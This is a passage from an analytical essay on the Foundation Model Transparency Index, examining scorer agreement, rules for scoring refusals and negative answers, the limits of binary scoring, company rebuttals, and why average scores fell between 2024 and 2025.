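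We therefore can't assume that xAI or Midjourney would have doubled their scores by writing a report. Small differences between companies that wrote their own reports and those that didn't are also unreliable. Amazon, for example, wrote its own report and scored 39, while DeepSeek did not and scored 32. That seven-point gap could easily come from how the team gathered the evidence. Anthropic's 11-point lead over OpenAI is more convincing, because OpenAI had the advantage of writing its own report and Anthropic did not.

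## Scoring each indicator and hearing the companies

In 2025, as in the earlier editions, two team members scored each indicator separately and then discussed any disagreements until they agreed. For 2023, the team merged the two scorers' sources and justifications and published them with the scores on GitHub, so readers can look up the reason for any score.

### How often the scorers agreed

| Edition | Scoring decisions | Disagreements | Agreement rate |
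|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% |

In 2023, the two researchers usually disagreed because one had overlooked relevant information or because they interpreted the indicator differently. The agreement rate barely changed in 2024, when companies began to write reports but the indicators stayed the same. It rose in 2025, when the team rewrote most of the indicators, so the rise is more likely due to clearer indicators than to the reports. Several companies also disclosed very little in 2025, which may have raised agreement because a blank is easy to score.

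The agreement rate overstates how well scorers agree, because two people who guessed would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of decisions on which the scorers agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If one scorer gives a point in a share $a$ of cases and the other in a share $b$, the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$.

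For 2023, Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67. With an agreement rate of 0.852, this implies that $p_e$ was about 0.55:

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.852 - 0.55}{1 - 0.55} \approx 0.67$$

The scorers would have agreed on about 55% of decisions by chance, and their actual agreement was about two-thirds of the way from that level to full agreement. The team calls this "substantial agreement", based on a commonly used scale from 1977.

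For the later editions, the team published agreement rates but not kappa. If both scorers gave points about as often as in the final scores, kappa was roughly 0.70 in 2024 and 0.78 in 2025. The same method gives 0.68 for 2023, close to the published value.

The disagreements amount to about 15 indicators per company in 2023 and 11 in 2025. The scorers settled all of them, but a different pair might have settled some differently, which is another reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points. Both scorers came from the team that wrote the indicators. Their agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but outsiders might read them differently. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues say future editions may use scorers from outside the research team.

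### What a disclosure must contain

A company generally has to state the relevant fact about the model being assessed, or point to a document that does. For example, under the 2023 notes on hardware, a company gets no point for naming the processors it generally uses, or for naming the type of processor without saying how many it used. An outside evaluation of the model's capabilities counts only if the results are public and the developer's own materials include or mention them. When the answer is a number, one significant figure is usually enough.

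Within these limits, the researchers scored generously in 2023. They usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point, and they often gave companies the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They acknowledge that some scores may therefore be higher than the documents justify. The 2024 edition kept the same standard for each indicator.

The 2025 indicators are stricter, but some leniency may remain. IBM earned the point for evaluating risks, and its report gives results for seven kinds of harm, such as deception and leaks of personal information. Wan and colleagues assessed IBM on Granite 3.3, but the results they quote are for Granite 3.0.

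### "We do not do this" and other negative answers

A company that has no positive answer to a question can say that it does not do what the question is about, that it does not have the information, or that it will not disclose it. The index treats these responses differently.

On many of the 2023 indicators, a company could earn the point by disclosing that it did not follow the practice in question. For example, it could earn the wages point by reporting that it does not pay its data workers, and the labour protections point by reporting that it does not protect them. This is consistent with scoring disclosure instead of conduct. A company that said nothing got no point, even if it had nothing to report. In 2024, open developers often missed points on model mitigations because they did not explicitly state that they had applied none.

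A single statement of this kind can be worth several points. In 2024, three of the 14 developers said they used no data workers from outside their organisation. The average score for the data labour subdomain was 50% with these three included and 36% without them, which implies they earned all or nearly all of its seven points. Their answers were informative, but most of the increase in the average from 17% in 2023 did not come from companies revealing how they treat outside workers.

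Some indicators require the company to do more than disclose information. In 2025, Mistral stated clearly that the weights of Medium 3 are closed, but only companies that release their weights earn the "open weights" point.

Since 2025, a company that says it does not have the information for an indicator has still earned the point if it names whoever does. This probably explains why Writer earned all five points for usage data, even though Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much its flagship model is used. IBM and Writer had both said they lack key usage information from the businesses that deploy their models.

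It is harder to tell how the 2023 edition scores a company that says it will not disclose something. Bommasani and colleagues write that they "award developers points if they explicitly disclose that they do not share information" about an indicator, which, read literally, means that a refusal earns the point. But OpenAI had explicitly refused to disclose GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware and training computation, and it scored 0 on all four indicators, so the team did not apply the sentence literally, at least in this case. The team may have meant companies that say they do not do something, which is what most of the notes on individual indicators describe.

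In 2025, refusals were much more common. For 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary. Such answers do not seem to have earned points. Google, for example, explained at length why it would not publish its training computation but got no point. Refusals that a contract requires are the exception to this scoring.

| Statement | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not do this" | Earns the point where the indicator's notes allow it | Depends on the indicator's notes |
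| "We do not have this information" | No general rule giving a point | Earns the point if the company names who has it |
| "We will not disclose this" | Ambiguous wording, but no point for GPT-4's refusals | No point in the published examples, unless a contract forbids disclosure |

Anyone running a similar assessment should record these answers separately, even if two of them earn the same score. Otherwise a reader who sees a 1 can't tell whether the company disclosed the information or only explained why it didn't.

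### What binary scoring hides

The team chose to score each indicator only 0 or 1 because researchers then judge only whether a disclosure meets a single threshold, which makes scoring simpler and less subjective. Binary scoring also encouraged the team to split complex topics into narrow questions that overlap less. With a scale from 0 to 5, two scorers would have to judge how good each disclosure is, and they would almost certainly agree less often.

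The drawback is that a company that just misses the standard gets the same 0 as one that discloses nothing. For example, the 2023 compute usage indicator is about whether a company discloses the computation required to build its model. The company should normally give a number of floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs, to one significant figure. It should also make clear whether the number covers a single training run or includes other work, such as experiments.

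All ten companies scored 0. Bommasani and colleagues were surprised by this, and they note that several companies had published information from which a reader could calculate an estimate or an upper bound. If a company trains a model on $N$ processors for $t$ seconds, and each processor can perform at most $F$ operations per second, the total computation $C$ cannot exceed

$$C \leq N \times t \times F$$

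Stability AI earned the points for hardware and for development time, so it had published $N$ and $t$, and manufacturers publish $F$. A reader could use these to work out a rough ceiling on the compute used for Stable Diffusion 2. But Stability AI got the same 0 for compute usage as Amazon, which had disclosed nothing that earned an upstream point. Stability AI's 0 doesn't mean that the public knew nothing about its compute usage, but it is defensible, since processors rarely run at full speed and the true figure could be far below the ceiling.

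The hardware indicator had a similar problem in 2025. AI21 Labs said it used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, and earned the point. Meta said it used 7.38 million processor-hours on Nvidia's H100 but did not say how many processors it had, which is apparently why it did not earn the point. Meta's figure is more useful for estimating computation. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the 16-bit precision commonly used for training, which puts the ceiling for Meta's total at about $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Readers can't calculate a ceiling for AI21 Labs because it did not say how long its processors ran.

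A company can also score 0 for something it does but does not fully disclose. The 2025 indicator "AI bug bounty" covers whether a developer runs a public programme that rewards people for finding flaws in its model. OpenAI earned the point because it described its programme in detail. Anthropic also had a programme but did not disclose key terms, so it got the same 0 as a company with no programme. The only other point that OpenAI earned and Anthropic missed was for the policy on keeping and deleting user data, because Anthropic had not made clear how a user's deletion request affects the training data for current and future models. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not, and finished 11 points ahead.

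Binary scoring also encourages companies to do the minimum, because once a company has the point, more detail doesn't raise its score. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave exact numbers for its hardware (768 Nvidia processors and 2,048 from Google). Its 2025 answer was vaguer but received the same score.

Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies might game the index by adding small amounts of information on the easiest indicators. They also worried that companies would collect points by stating that they do not share something and justifying it. The 2025 edition made the first tactic harder by raising the standard for many indicators. But it also gave companies example answers to follow, which makes it easier to write answers just to earn points. This isn't necessarily bad, because a company that imitates an example containing useful facts has to publish the same kind of facts.

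### How companies contest their scores

In 2023, the team sent each company its 100 scores with the sources and justifications, and gave it two working weeks to respond. The correspondence was private. All ten companies replied, and eight of them contested a total of 70 scores, an average of 8.75 each. Those eight companies gained a net total of 10 points, an average of 1.25 each.

The low success rate could mean that the original scores were mostly right. Companies that challenged a score had often misunderstood an indicator or a justification, and the team clarified some definitions as a result. But the researchers were judging objections to their own work, and no outsider reviewed their decisions, so the success rate alone isn't enough to judge how accurate the scores were.

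In 2024, companies and researchers discussed the scoring more, exchanging emails and meeting by video over several weeks. Each company then checked its final report and approved it for publication. The reports also show where a company disclosed something useful but not enough to earn a point, which partly makes up for the information lost in binary scoring.

In 2025, companies had one week to give a first response, and many then continued the discussion by email and in meetings. The team also sent initial scores to the companies that had not submitted reports, and Anthropic and DeepSeek responded. On average, companies updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66. A few scores also changed because the team was making its standards consistent across companies.

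These averages probably cover only the seven companies that wrote their own reports. Scores change by whole points, so an average of 9.71 is possible with seven companies (68 points in total) but not with 13. If so, companies gained about one point for every two indicators they updated.

Companies did much better at contesting their scores than in 2023, when they could gain a point only by showing that the team had missed or misread something. New information now counts, so a company that scores 0 on an indicator can read why its answer fell short, find the missing fact internally and gain the point by making that fact public in the report.

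However, the final score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exchange, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. A company with a helpful contact person and a quick legal department can gain several points that an equally open but busier company misses. Publishing each company's score before and after its response would help readers see how much it disclosed unprompted.

### Why the average fell in 2025

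The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decline in transparency but acknowledge that changes in the indicators, companies, flagship models and reporting may have contributed.

One way to separate these causes is to look only at the nine companies that the team scored in both years. Seven of them fell:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
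|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published mean.

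The averages for different groups of companies show how much the comparison depends on who is in it:

| Group | 2024 mean | 2025 mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored in each year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine companies scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from the change of companies. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged 63, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The newcomers also scored low partly because none of them wrote its own report.

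Among the seven companies that wrote reports in both years, the average hardly changed, because the large gains of IBM and Writer nearly cancelled out the large losses of the other five. Most of the companies that were scored in both years received lower scores in 2025, but it is much less clear that the industry as a whole became 17 points less transparent.

The six companies in all three editions saw their scores rise in 2024 and fall in 2025. Their average went from 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon kept most of their 2024 gains, while Meta and OpenAI ended well below their 2023 scores.

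The new indicators still affect all of these comparisons, so Wan and colleagues also compared what companies disclosed on the nine indicators that stayed the same in all three editions. They describe individual changes but do not report an average score for the nine.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives examples of information that companies stopped disclosing. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company gave the equivalent information in 2025. AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions.

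Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of behaviour Meta tried to prevent, such as help with crimes and unqualified medical advice. Meta published no technical report or similar list for Llama 4. For GPT-4, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage policy, including when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. OpenAI gave much less detail about enforcement in its document on o3.

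So at least part of the decline is real, but these selected examples can't show how much. Nine indicators are also a small sample for measuring a trend across 100. A team that plans to repeat an assessment should keep a larger set of questions unchanged and publish a separate score for them each time, even if it rewrites the rest.
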